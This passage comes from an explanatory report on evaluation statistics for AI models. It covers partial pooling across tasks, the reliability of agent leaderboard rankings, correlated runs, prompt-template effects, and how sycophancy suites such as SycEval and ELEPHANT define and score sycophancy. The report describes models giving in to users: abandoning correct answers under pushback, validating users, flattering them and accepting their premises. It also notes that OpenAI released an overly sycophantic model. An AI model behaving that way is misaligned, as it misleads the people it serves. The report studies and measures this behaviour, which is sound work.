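| Questions of this kind | 10 | 2.7 points |

With ten runs, the uncertainty about the wider claim is more than four times as large. More runs would bring the value in the second row close to zero, but the value in the last row would stay at about 2.7.

Keller and colleagues also used a generalized linear mixed model, a form of partial pooling that suits right-or-wrong answers. Its simplest form sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, NIST shows that this method gave the narrowest intervals, averages over repeated runs gave wider ones, and the simple one-run formula gave the widest. The scores were similar across methods.

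Narrower intervals mean fewer false negatives, but the mixed model gains this precision by making more assumptions. Keller and colleagues found in simulations that it can estimate generalized accuracy correctly. NIST adds that the statistical model must be well specified. If it isn't, the intervals may be too narrow and the analyst may report differences that don't exist.

The fit also helps an evaluator decide whether to repeat questions or add new ones. The tested models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions. Adding new questions would therefore help more on the tables task, and repeating questions would help more on the fallacies task.

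The estimated difficulties can also show that questions aren't exchangeable. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, so an analyst should include the subject as a predictor. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models.

### Ranking agents on nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 agent runs, nearly all from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The benchmarks include web browsing, programming, scientific computing and airline customer service. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and 11 of the scaffolds appear on just one.

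For each benchmark, they split the variation in results into parts. The reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n_T + σ_MS²/n_S + σ_e²/(n_T·n_S))

σ_M² is the variance of the lasting differences between models. σ_MT² is the model-by-task interaction, σ_MS² is the interaction between model and scaffold, and σ_e² is everything left over. n_T and n_S are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds.

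Reliability has the same form as the shrinkage weight w, with models as the groups. A reliability of 0.15 means a partially pooled estimate would keep only 15 per cent of a model's distance from the average model.

Reliability also implies a rate of sign errors. If the true differences and the errors are normally distributed, the chance that a ranking puts two randomly chosen models in the wrong order is arccos(√reliability)/π. The last column of this table applies that formula to the estimates that Hardy and colleagues published:

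| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | The same with unlimited tasks | Chance of ordering two models wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 13% |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 14% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 21% |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 24% |
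| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 29% |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 31% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 36% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 37% |

For complete systems, the chance of a wrong order is only about 2 to 8 per cent.

Having many tasks isn't enough for a benchmark to rank models reliably. USACO and Online-Mind2Web have the most tasks but rank models poorly, while CORE-Bench Hard ranks them best with 45 tasks. Even with unlimited tasks, no benchmark's reliability in ranking models would rise by more than 0.10, mainly because a model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another.

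Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely model rankings would match if the same models attempted the same tasks under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are very uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95 per cent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

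A grader can impose the same kind of limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses benchmarks where language models judge the answers, and shows that adding questions does not reduce the error from a judge that favours particular systems. The smallest difference between two systems that such a benchmark can detect is about 1.96 × √(2σ_δ²), where σ_δ² is the variance of that error. If the error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the benchmark could not detect a gap smaller than about 8 points, even with unlimited questions. Using three judges would lower that to about 5.

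### Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues fitted one hierarchical model to the data from all nine benchmarks to rank the AI models. In one version of the analysis, consistent differences between AI models made up only about 3 per cent of the variance, compared with about 33 per cent for differences between tasks within a benchmark and 26 per cent for differences between benchmarks. The task and benchmark differences cancel out when AI models attempt the same tasks.

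The ranking depends on how the variance between models compares with the variance of the interactions. On the log-odds scale, the variance between models is about 0.61. The interaction variances are about 0.27 for model by benchmark, 0.13 for model by scaffold, and 0.30 for the three-way interaction of model, benchmark and scaffold.

Suppose an evaluator uses one scaffold and enough tasks to make task-level noise negligible. With one benchmark, the error variance is 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30 = 0.70, and the reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.70), or about 0.46. With nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and 0.30 terms shrink to a ninth, so the error variance falls to about 0.19 and the reliability rises to about 0.76. Hardy and colleagues project reliabilities of 0.44 and 0.75 for a fixed total number of tasks. The chance of a sign error, meaning that two random models are ordered wrongly, would fall from about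 27 per cent to 17 per cent.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of evaluations.

These gains apply when the claim is about agentic tasks in general. A buyer who needs an agent only for airline customer service wants to measure a model's special strength at airline tasks, so spreading the budget over eight other benchmarks would be a mistake.

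The gains also depend on which benchmarks the evaluator includes. Hardy and colleagues refitted the analysis without each benchmark in turn, and removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability the most. Much of that benchmark's contribution came from one scaffold, CORE Agent, which separated the models especially well. Removing any one language model made little difference.

### Does the hierarchical ranking predict better?

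Hardy and colleagues had no true ranking to check against, so they used four other agent benchmarks instead. They compared ranking the models by the hierarchical estimate with ranking them by a plain average of each model's scores. When one of the four overlapped with a benchmark on the leaderboard, they left the overlapping benchmark out of both rankings.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. (This is not the τ used in partial pooling.) The mean τ with the outside benchmarks was 0.789 for the hierarchical ranking and 0.463 for the plain average. If there are no ties, the hierarchical ranking agreed with the outside benchmarks on about 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for the plain average.

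Those figures rest on very few models. Three of the outside benchmarks shared only six or seven models with the leaderboard, and the fourth shared 20. The hierarchical ranking did better on all four, but the 95 per cent interval for its advantage included zero each time. A combined analysis with 52 observations also favoured it, by 0.632 to 0.430, though many of those observations come from the same models on several leaderboards.

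It's also unclear how much of the advantage comes from partial pooling. Most models were tested on only some of the benchmarks, so a plain average is higher for models tested on the easier ones. The hierarchical model corrects for that, but so would an ordinary regression with a term for each benchmark and no shrinkage. A fairer test of partial pooling would compare the hierarchical model with that regression.

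Hardy and colleagues compared the joint fit with hierarchical models fitted to each benchmark alone. The joint rankings correlated with the published scores at 0.62 to 0.96, and the single-benchmark rankings at only 0.11 to 0.34. As they warn, this does not prove the joint fit more accurate, because the published scores include the help each model got from its scaffold, which both fits try to remove. The comparison does show that a single benchmark usually has too little data to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

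Even with the joint fit, the order of many neighbouring models is uncertain, and the probability that one is better than the other is often close to one half. Some models also move from one quarter of the ranking to another when the hierarchical estimates replace the published scores. A leaderboard that lists 54 models in a single column does not show this uncertainty or these shifts.

Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are all very similar, the between-model variance σ_M² is small, and even an excellent benchmark will look unreliable. A ranking can also be perfectly repeatable even if the benchmark doesn't measure what it is meant to.

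The estimates don't transfer to sycophancy either. All nine benchmarks measure capability, by recording whether an agent completed a task. Sycophancy is a behaviour that developers can increase or reduce through training between releases, so the variance between models could be much larger. The interaction between model and benchmark could be larger too, since sycophancy suites sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders. Evaluators would need to fit a similar statistical model to sycophancy data to estimate these variances.

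### Runs that vary too much

Most of the calculations above assume that the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, which requires every attempt to be independent and have the same probability of success. Real agent runs often break this assumption. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time.

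They replaced the binomial with the beta-binomial distribution described earlier, in this form:

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here p is the average success rate and φ controls how similar the tasks are. A large φ makes the model close to the binomial, while a small one pushes the tasks' success rates towards 0 and 1. The beta-binomial model fitted the GAIA results better.

For an average over tasks with m attempts each, the variance is larger than the binomial formula implies by a factor of

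1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ = 1/(1 + φ)

ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. If every task is all-or-nothing, ρ is 1 and ten attempts are worth no more than one. For a model that passes half of 165 such tasks, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points and the correct figure is 3.9. An analyst who compared two equally good models on separate samples of such tasks, using the binomial formula, would announce a difference about 54 per cent of the time.

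For a claim about only these 165 tasks, the correction instead reduces the estimated uncertainty. If the model always gets the same result on each task, the binomial formula overstates the uncertainty, because the model's score on these tasks is known almost exactly.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) splits the variance in reasoning benchmark results into parts. Differences between repeated runs account for only 0.6 per cent of the variance when comparing models and 1.2 per cent when comparing reasoning strategies. These figures can understate how much results vary between runs, because they cover only shifts that affect a whole run. If a model gets different questions right in each run, its total score may hardly change, and the variation is counted in the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the variance.

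Evaluators need repeated runs to separate a real interaction from random noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore uses three runs for each combination of system, question and judge.

### Prompts and models that are not independent

Results on different questions can be correlated, just as results from repeated attempts can. RACE-H, one of the reasoning benchmarks in the HiBayES comparison, has several questions about each reading passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model has no level for passages, so it treats all 3,498 questions as independent.

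The same factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives the size of this effect, where m is now the number of questions per passage. With three or four questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the true standard error is about 30 per cent larger than the usual formula gives. A test at the 5 per cent level would produce false positives about 13 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, the rate would be about 8 per cent.

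When an analyst compares two AI models question by question, the only remaining correlation between questions comes from passages that suit one model better than the other. The analyst can account for this by adding a passage level to the hierarchical model. A sycophancy suite that puts the same false claim into 20 slightly different prompts needs a similar level for claims.

Dependence between questions is unlikely to overturn GPT-4o's lead on BoolQ. The lead has a t-value of 5.18, so it would stay significant unless the usual formula understated the variance by a factor of about seven. Smaller leads, which are common among similar models, could lose significance with a much smaller understatement.

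Models on a leaderboard can also be near-copies of each other. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 models and found only 869 distinct versions, which came from 50 combinations of base family and size. It argues that this duplication does little harm to estimates of question difficulty but inflates any count taken across models. Hardy and colleagues count the same language model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, so their 54 models are not all independent either. Adding a family level, as described earlier, would account for some of this dependence.

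### Five laboratory tasks, fitted both ways

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that offers a direct comparison of separate fitting and partial pooling. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models while attempting five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The groups to pool or separate are the tasks, and the quantity of interest is the risk ratio, the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

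The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62). Differences on individual tasks, tested separately, were not significant, although the group with language models did better on four of the five. The difference closest to significance was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with language models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059).

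After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models. Two estimated the effect on each task separately, and two used partial pooling across tasks. Within each pair, one model used task totals and the other used data from individual participants, allowing for differences in skill. The model with partial pooling and individual participants did best in cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts data left out of the fit.

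| Analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that language models help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test, three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | – |
| Partial pooling, three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| Partial pooling, a new task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

Partial pooling reversed the direction of the main estimate. The direct test depends on nine people who completed all three tasks, while the pooled estimate also uses hundreds of successes and failures on individual tasks, and most of those tasks slightly favoured language models. Partial pooling also reversed the result for task 5 in the invented sycophancy suite, where A's lead across the tasks outweighed B's small raw lead on that one.

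Neither analysis shows that language models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned to accept a benefit at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test, which roughly corresponds to a 95 per cent probability of a benefit, and both pooled figures are well below that. Partial pooling mainly lowered the upper limit for the core tasks, from 2.62 to 2.35.

The lack of significance is also only weak evidence against a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. If language models did double the odds, a false negative was more likely than a significant result.

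Pooling required judgements that separate tests did not. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task measures a distinct skill. The pooled analysis treats the effects on those tasks as draws from a common population. The two positions are compatible, since effects on different skills can still be exchangeable, but five tasks are too few to check whether these effects are. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt one of the other tasks, and a shared measure of skill only partly accounts for the resulting link between outcomes.

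A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks that the trial had planned to test would have made one result non-significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. The p-value was 0.025, above the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

All four Bayesian fits gave broadly similar estimates of the average effect of language models on laboratory work, but their estimates for individual tasks differed. The choice of fit therefore mattered more for conclusions about a particular task than for conclusions about whether language models help in general.

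Hong and colleagues learned more by recording how far each participant got on each task, instead of only whether they finished. When they fitted these data separately for four of the tasks, without pooling, the probability that language models helped people progress ranged from 81 to 96 per cent.

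## Studies of how sycophancy is measured

Pooling sycophancy suites makes sense only if a model's result on one suite helps predict its result on the others. Results on two of the best-known suites seem to predict each other very poorly. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one and the least sycophantic on the other.

### SycEval and ELEPHANT

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model changes its answer to a factual question when a user disputes it. They put 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then challenged each answer eight times. The challenges argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Four followed the model's answer in the same conversation, and four came without that earlier answer. Each set of four escalated from a bare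 objection to one with a citation.

Fanous and colleagues counted any change of answer as sycophantic. They call a change from right to wrong "regressive" and one from wrong to right "progressive". Across the three models, 58 per cent of the scored responses were sycophantic by this definition, and about three quarters of those were progressive.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, studied personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to abandon. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", meaning the image a person wants to have of themselves. They tested 11 models for four forms of it:

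- validation, or endorsing the user's feelings and perspective
- indirectness, or hedging instead of giving clear guidance
- framing, or accepting a doubtful premise
- moral sycophancy, or siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking

The prompts included 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, and 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. Most scores are the model's rate minus a baseline. For the first two datasets, the baseline is the rate among people who answered the same prompts. On the general requests, models validated the user 72 per cent of the time, while people did so 22 per cent of the time. In 48 per cent of the conflicts, models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

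### Gemini first and Gemini last

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, cite the opposite rankings as evidence that the two suites measure different things. The original papers do contain the reversal:

| Model | SycEval, all changes | SycEval, right to wrong only | ELEPHANT, average of 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62.5% | 9.3% | 23 points |
| Claude | 57.4% | 18.3% | 41 points |
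| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 14.4% | 58 points |

The last column is a simple average of the scores that Cheng and colleagues published for each dataset and form of sycophancy. Gemini had or tied for the lowest score on seven of the 11.

But none of the three models is known to be the same version in both studies. SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT used the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. The GPT-4o versions date from May and November 2024. SycEval gives no version number for Claude Sonnet, while ELEPHANT used 3.7. Some of the reversal could therefore come from differences between the model versions rather than between the suites. Also, with only three models, two unrelated rankings will be exact opposites one time in six.

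The reversal also depends on counting progressive changes, from wrong to right, as sycophancy. If only changes from right to wrong count, Gemini has the lowest rate in SycEval too. Ye and colleagues describe progressive sycophancy as agreeing with an incorrect rebuttal, but in SycEval the rebuttal in those cases argues for the correct answer. In their own survey of experts, Ye and colleagues coded a change from an incorrect to a correct answer after pushback as non-sycophantic. Counting such changes is defensible because a model that yields to every objection will sometimes yield to a good one, but a model that reconsiders and finds its mistake gets the same score.

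The right-to-wrong column is also hard to compare across models, because a model can only switch from a right answer if it gave one. At least 53 per cent of Gemini's scored responses followed a wrong first answer, so at most 47 per cent followed a right one. Gemini switched to a wrong answer in at least 20 per cent of those. The minimum is 25 per cent for GPT-4o and 30 per cent for Claude. The true rates could be higher, and the models could rank in a different order.

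The three models were not scored on the same questions either. Fanous and colleagues excluded refusals and irrelevant responses, which left 816 of Gemini's 2,000 sets of four challenges, compared with 1,334 for Claude and 1,686 for GPT-4o. *Talked Out of the Truth* also scored its models on different questions, because it counted only those that each model first answered correctly. It therefore repeated the comparison on the 126 questions that all five of its models answered correctly. This lowered the sycophancy rates but did not change the conclusions about how the models compare. SycEval's ranking also needs to be checked on the questions for which all three of its models were scored.

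A fair test of whether the suites disagree would run both on the same model versions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this, applying SycEval, ELEPHANT and an older set of opinion questions to the same models at different stages of training.

### What researchers count as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. The model can defer to the user's position, which may be verifiable or subjective, or to the user as a person, meaning their traits or emotions. It can do either openly or by subtler means such as tone and omission, which makes eight categories. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a factual error, which is where SycEval belongs. Only one covered subtle deference to a user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for their work.

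They also surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written a paper in the review. Of the 106, 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and the reliability of a single researcher's ratings was only 0.184. The average over all 106 had a reliability of 0.960, because averaging so many ratings removes most of the individual disagreement. The average is therefore precise but a poor guide to what any one researcher means by "sycophancy".

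Most of the disagreement was about deference to the person. Open forms, such as unwarranted praise, averaged 1.15, about the same as deference to the user's position. Subtle forms averaged 0.14, close to neutral. If one developer reduced flattery and another reduced softened criticism, both could claim to have reduced sycophancy, but many experts would accept only the first claim.

The survey is about what "sycophancy" means, but pooling scores for two behaviours depends on whether models that show more of one also show more of the other. Two behaviours can both count as sycophancy and still vary independently across models.

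### Whether the kinds rise and fall together

The most direct evidence is the correlation between scores across models. According to *PARROT* (2025), the tests in Syco-bench, an earlier suite, correlate with one another at less than 0.3. These tests cover behaviours such as picking sides, mirroring the user and accepting delusions. If two tests correlate at 0.3 across models and the scores are normally distributed, they will rank a random pair of models in the same order only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

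Cheng and colleagues' published scores allow a similar check within ELEPHANT, because three of the forms appear in both the general advice requests and the Reddit posts. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the two datasets is 0.85 for indirectness, 0.62 for framing and −0.14 for validation. A model that hedges with one group of users therefore tends to hedge with the other, but how often a model validates people asking for general advice is a poor guide to how often it validates people who have behaved badly. The validation correlation depends heavily on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which validated the least of all on general requests and nearly the most on the Reddit posts. Without it, the correlation is 0.29. With 11 models, all these correlations are rough, and the 95 per cent interval for validation runs from about −0.7 to 0.5.

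Researchers have also looked for separate kinds of sycophancy inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activations on examples with and without a behaviour, and used the average difference as a "direction" for that behaviour. Adding a multiple of the direction while the model is running, which is called steering, makes the behaviour more or less common. In Qwen3-30B, steering agreement with false claims changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across the model's layers, while the rates of praise and agreement with true claims changed by at most 1.0 point. The separation was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

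Most of these tests used simple arithmetic and factual statements, and Vennemeyer and colleagues had no naturalistic benchmark for praise. They explain that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a single thing because a direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for both agreement and praise, so steering along it changes both. Training could also change both at once. If developers usually reduce agreement and praise together, the two will correlate across released models even though researchers can steer them separately. The steering results show that an analyst shouldn't assume such a correlation, but they don't rule it out.

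*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of pooling. In three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated statements about the chatbot's behaviour. The final scale uses eight of these statements, which fall into three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A model with three factors fitted the ratings much better than a model with one, but the factors correlated moderately, at 0.27 to 0.62 in one study and 0.44 to 0.58 in the next. A general factor common to all eight statements accounted for an estimated 70 per cent of the variance in total scores in the first of these two studies and 61 per cent in the second.

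That may not carry over to comparisons between AI models, but if it did, it would justify a good deal of shrinkage towards a common mean. In those two studies, Rehani and colleagues instructed chatbots to be either very agreeable and flattering or challenging. Such instructions push agreement and flattery in the same direction, which raises the correlation between them. Ordinary models differ in less coordinated ways. The instructions also had a much weaker effect on excitement than on the other two factors, so excitement fits least well into a pooled score.

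### When the template decides

Two suites can give different results because they measure different behaviours or because their prompts are worded differently. Most suites insert each question into a fixed template, and the template can favour one model over another.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited the templates in SycEval. Fanous and colleagues had found that, on algebra problems, models gave way 62 per cent of the time when the challenge came before their answer and 57 per cent when it came after. They attributed the difference to timing, but the wording differed too. A challenge that comes first has to include an alternative answer, because there is no answer yet to dispute. At the two weakest levels of challenge, the later version is only a statement that the model is wrong. Gupta and colleagues wrote a later challenge that includes an alternative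 answer and tested it on three small open-weight models.

The follow rate is how often the model's final answer matches what the user asserted. Naming an answer raised this rate by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both templates named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests.

The template also changed the order of two of the models. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers more often than Qwen2.5-3B under the original later challenge (29.3 per cent against 18.5 per cent), but slightly less often under the earlier challenge (22.7 per cent against 24.6 per cent). This reversal is weak evidence, because the gap under the earlier challenge is small and the two models answered different sets of questions.

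A second experiment tested both models on the same 36 questions, all of which both answered correctly when nobody challenged them. Automatic grading requires answers in a fixed format, so templates often include an instruction to reply with, for example, a single letter. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's challenge to the original question. The move raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, so the gap between the models changed by 26.8 points (p = 0.0059).

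This did not reverse their order, because Qwen2.5-3B caved far more often under both templates, but it would reverse the order of models with closer rates. Suppose model A caves 20 per cent of the time and model B 30 per cent when the instruction is in the challenge. If moving the instruction has the same effects as in the experiment, A rises to 39 per cent and B falls to about 22. Without any change to either model, A goes from 10 points better than B to 17 points worse.

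The evidence for this interaction is moderate. It remains significant after a Holm correction across the six tests that Gupta and colleagues regard as their main hypotheses, but not after one across all 41 comparisons in the paper. They also changed the instruction's wording slightly when they moved it. In a second version with free-form answers, they kept the wording identical, and moving the instruction changed the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B by 6.1 points (p = 0.0475), much less than in the first version. They did not test any frontier models.

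In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) found a similar effect in larger models. They took 100 factual questions and told each model that the user and a friend had bet on the answer. The user was right exactly half the time, so an unbiased model would name the user as the winner in 50 per cent of cases. A Gemini 2.5 model did so in 56 per cent and GPT-4o in 53. Mistral Large named the user in 45 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 43, so both favoured the friend. When the user instead gave one answer and asked "Am I right?", Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no longer biased against the user.

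Ben Natan and Tsur ran each prompt 50 times at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and then analysed the runs as if they were independent. If all 50 runs of a prompt gave the same answer and different prompts were independent, GPT-4o's small bias in the bets would not be significant, but the other three biases still would be.

### Why pooling cannot remove a template effect

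Write μ for the average gap between two models over all reasonable templates, λ_t for the amount by which template t shifts that gap, and θ_i for the further shift on prompt i:

gap on prompt i = μ + λ_t + θ_i + noise

If every prompt uses the same template, every gap contains the same λ_t, just as every task in a single suite carries that suite's shift. Complete pooling includes λ_t in the average, separate fitting leaves it in each estimate, and partial pooling shrinks the estimates towards a mean that contains it. Extra prompts only help estimate μ + λ_t more precisely. Templates are at least much easier to add than suites.

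With T templates, each of them used for both models, the template's contribution to the standard error is

η / √T

where η is the standard deviation of λ_t. The free-form result of Gupta and colleagues implies an η of very roughly 4 points (6.1 divided by √2). With one template, a gap smaller than about 8 points would then not be significant for a claim about templates in general, even with unlimited prompts. With ten templates, the limit falls to about 3 points. Their multiple-choice result implies an η of about 19 points, and no study with two templates can say which figure is more typical.

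Some rankings are much more robust than this suggests. Neuhof and Benjamini found stable ranks on the MMLU exam across many wordings. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far a model defers to a user's beliefs, reports that changing the AI judge altered the order only of models that were statistically tied. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge reversed none of the significant differences in the sample it graded. The ranking also remained stable when the users' claims were resampled. These checks support pooling the claims within that suite, but they cover only the judge and the choice of claims. A suite can pass both checks and still produce a ranking that depends on its template.

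### Averages of opposite gaps

ELEPHANT compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o without the problem of mismatched versions. GPT-5, which OpenAI said it had trained to be less sycophantic, scored lower than GPT-4o on eight of the 11 measures, and its average was about 20 points lower. The three exceptions all concern framing: GPT-5 accepted the user's premise more often than GPT-4o on three of four datasets, by 7 to 11 points. The average does not show this increase, which matters to people who rely on a model to question their assumptions.

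The average can also hide a difference completely. Suppose A is 8 points less sycophantic than B on a factual suite and 8 points more sycophantic on an advice suite, and each gap has a standard error of 1 point. The average gap is zero, with a 95 per cent interval of −1.4 to +1.4. An analyst who pools the suites completely could confidently report that the models are equivalent, although they differ substantially on both suites. A hierarchical model would at least reveal a problem, because with only two gaps so far apart, its interval for the average over all suites of this kind would extend about 100 points in each direction.

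Rehani and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their studies. People trusted obsequious chatbots less (a correlation of −0.26) and excited ones more (0.24). The total sycophancy score had almost no relationship with trust (−0.08).

Reporting each kind of sycophancy separately avoids these problems but requires many more comparisons. ELEPHANT's 11 models form 55 pairs, and comparing each pair on 11 scores makes 605 comparisons. If all the models were equal, about 30 of these comparisons would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

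A strict correction is practical in a suite this large. The 95 per cent margin of error on each score is under 4 points, so even after a Bonferroni correction for all 605 comparisons, any gap above about 11 points is significant. Nine of the 11 gaps between GPT-4o and Gemini are larger than that. With 200 prompts per score instead of thousands, the same correction would require a gap of roughly 15 to 20 points, and most real differences between similar models would become false negatives.

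### Pooling within a kind

As a compromise between pooling all tasks and separating them all, the analyst can share information only between tasks that measure the same kind of sycophancy. The model is the same as for developer families, with kinds in place of families. The true gaps on tasks of kind k vary around a mean φ_k with standard deviation τ, and the analyst reports each φ_k separately. With only two or three kinds, estimating each φ_k independently is safer than shrinking them towards one another.

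The average of the six gaps in the earlier example (−12, −9, −6, −3, +2 and +4 points) was not significant for a claim about tasks of this kind. If the first three tasks test resistance to false claims and the last three test personal advice, the average gaps are −9 and +1. Within each kind, the gaps vary less than noise alone would usually produce, so the estimate of τ is zero and each average has a standard error of 2.3. The z-scores are −3.9 for false claims and 0.4 for advice. The analyst can therefore say that A is less sycophantic than B about facts, which could not be concluded from the pooled average, but has no evidence of a difference in advice.

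An estimate of zero for τ from so few tasks is unreliable. If τ were 4.8 points within each kind of task, as it was across all six, the z-score for false claims would be −2.5, still beyond the ±2.24 threshold for two tests with a Bonferroni correction.

The bigger danger is sorting tasks into kinds after seeing the results. There are ten ways to divide six tasks into two groups of three, and this division gives the largest possible difference between the groups. An analyst looking for a convincing division would always find it, even if the tasks had no real kinds. Meaningless labels would produce the same division one time in ten even if they were fixed in advance. The taxonomy of Ye and colleagues is useful because an analyst can assign tasks to its cells before running any model.

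Eight cells are probably too many, since most suites would have only one or two tasks in each. In the expert survey, ratings did not differ significantly between verifiable and subjective positions, or between a person's traits and emotions. This supports merging those cells when defining sycophancy, but scores from many models are needed to test whether the tasks in them are close enough to exchangeable to pool.

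The evidence so far suggests starting with separate groups for right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes, and separate groups for agreement with false claims and for praise. Indirectness looks safe to pool across the two ELEPHANT datasets, but validation does not, even though it has the same name and grader in both. Each kind of sycophancy also needs several templates, or its φ_k will include the template's shift.

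### One model for many uses

A broad average is a reasonable target for the many people who have to choose one model for everything. A company that buys a single assistant for its staff cannot use model A for facts and model B for advice, so it wants to know which will be less sycophantic across all its staff's conversations.

The average then needs weights that match those conversations. Take the two models whose gaps were −8 points on facts and +8 on advice. If 80 per cent of the company's conversations are about facts, the average gap is

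0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 8 = −4.8 points

with a standard error of about 0.8, so A is clearly the better choice. At 50 per cent the models tie, and below that B is better. The standard error is small because the company is not generalising to new kinds, but it still assumes that each suite represents its kind well.

An unweighted mean over suites weights each kind of sycophancy by how many suites researchers happen to have written for it. In the review, 44 of the 70 papers cover open agreement with a factual error and only 12 cover open praise, so such a mean would mostly describe how models handle factual errors.

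The weights should also reflect harm. Abandoning a correct answer about a medicine is worse than hedging about a friend's party, and a buyer may reasonably count it as ten times worse. Two buyers who use different weights could both be right to choose different models from the same data.

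## Developers' reports and behaviour in use

Few buyers run sycophancy suites themselves. They rely on what developers publish, usually in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how the developer tested it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) claims that GPT-5's main model performed nearly three times better than GPT-4o on sycophancy. The overall claim is probably right, because a test on live users also showed an improvement. But OpenAI published only one test score per model, so outsiders can't tell whether any particular kind of sycophancy got worse.

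A few months earlier, OpenAI had released a very sycophantic model by mistake, after tests that mostly looked good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

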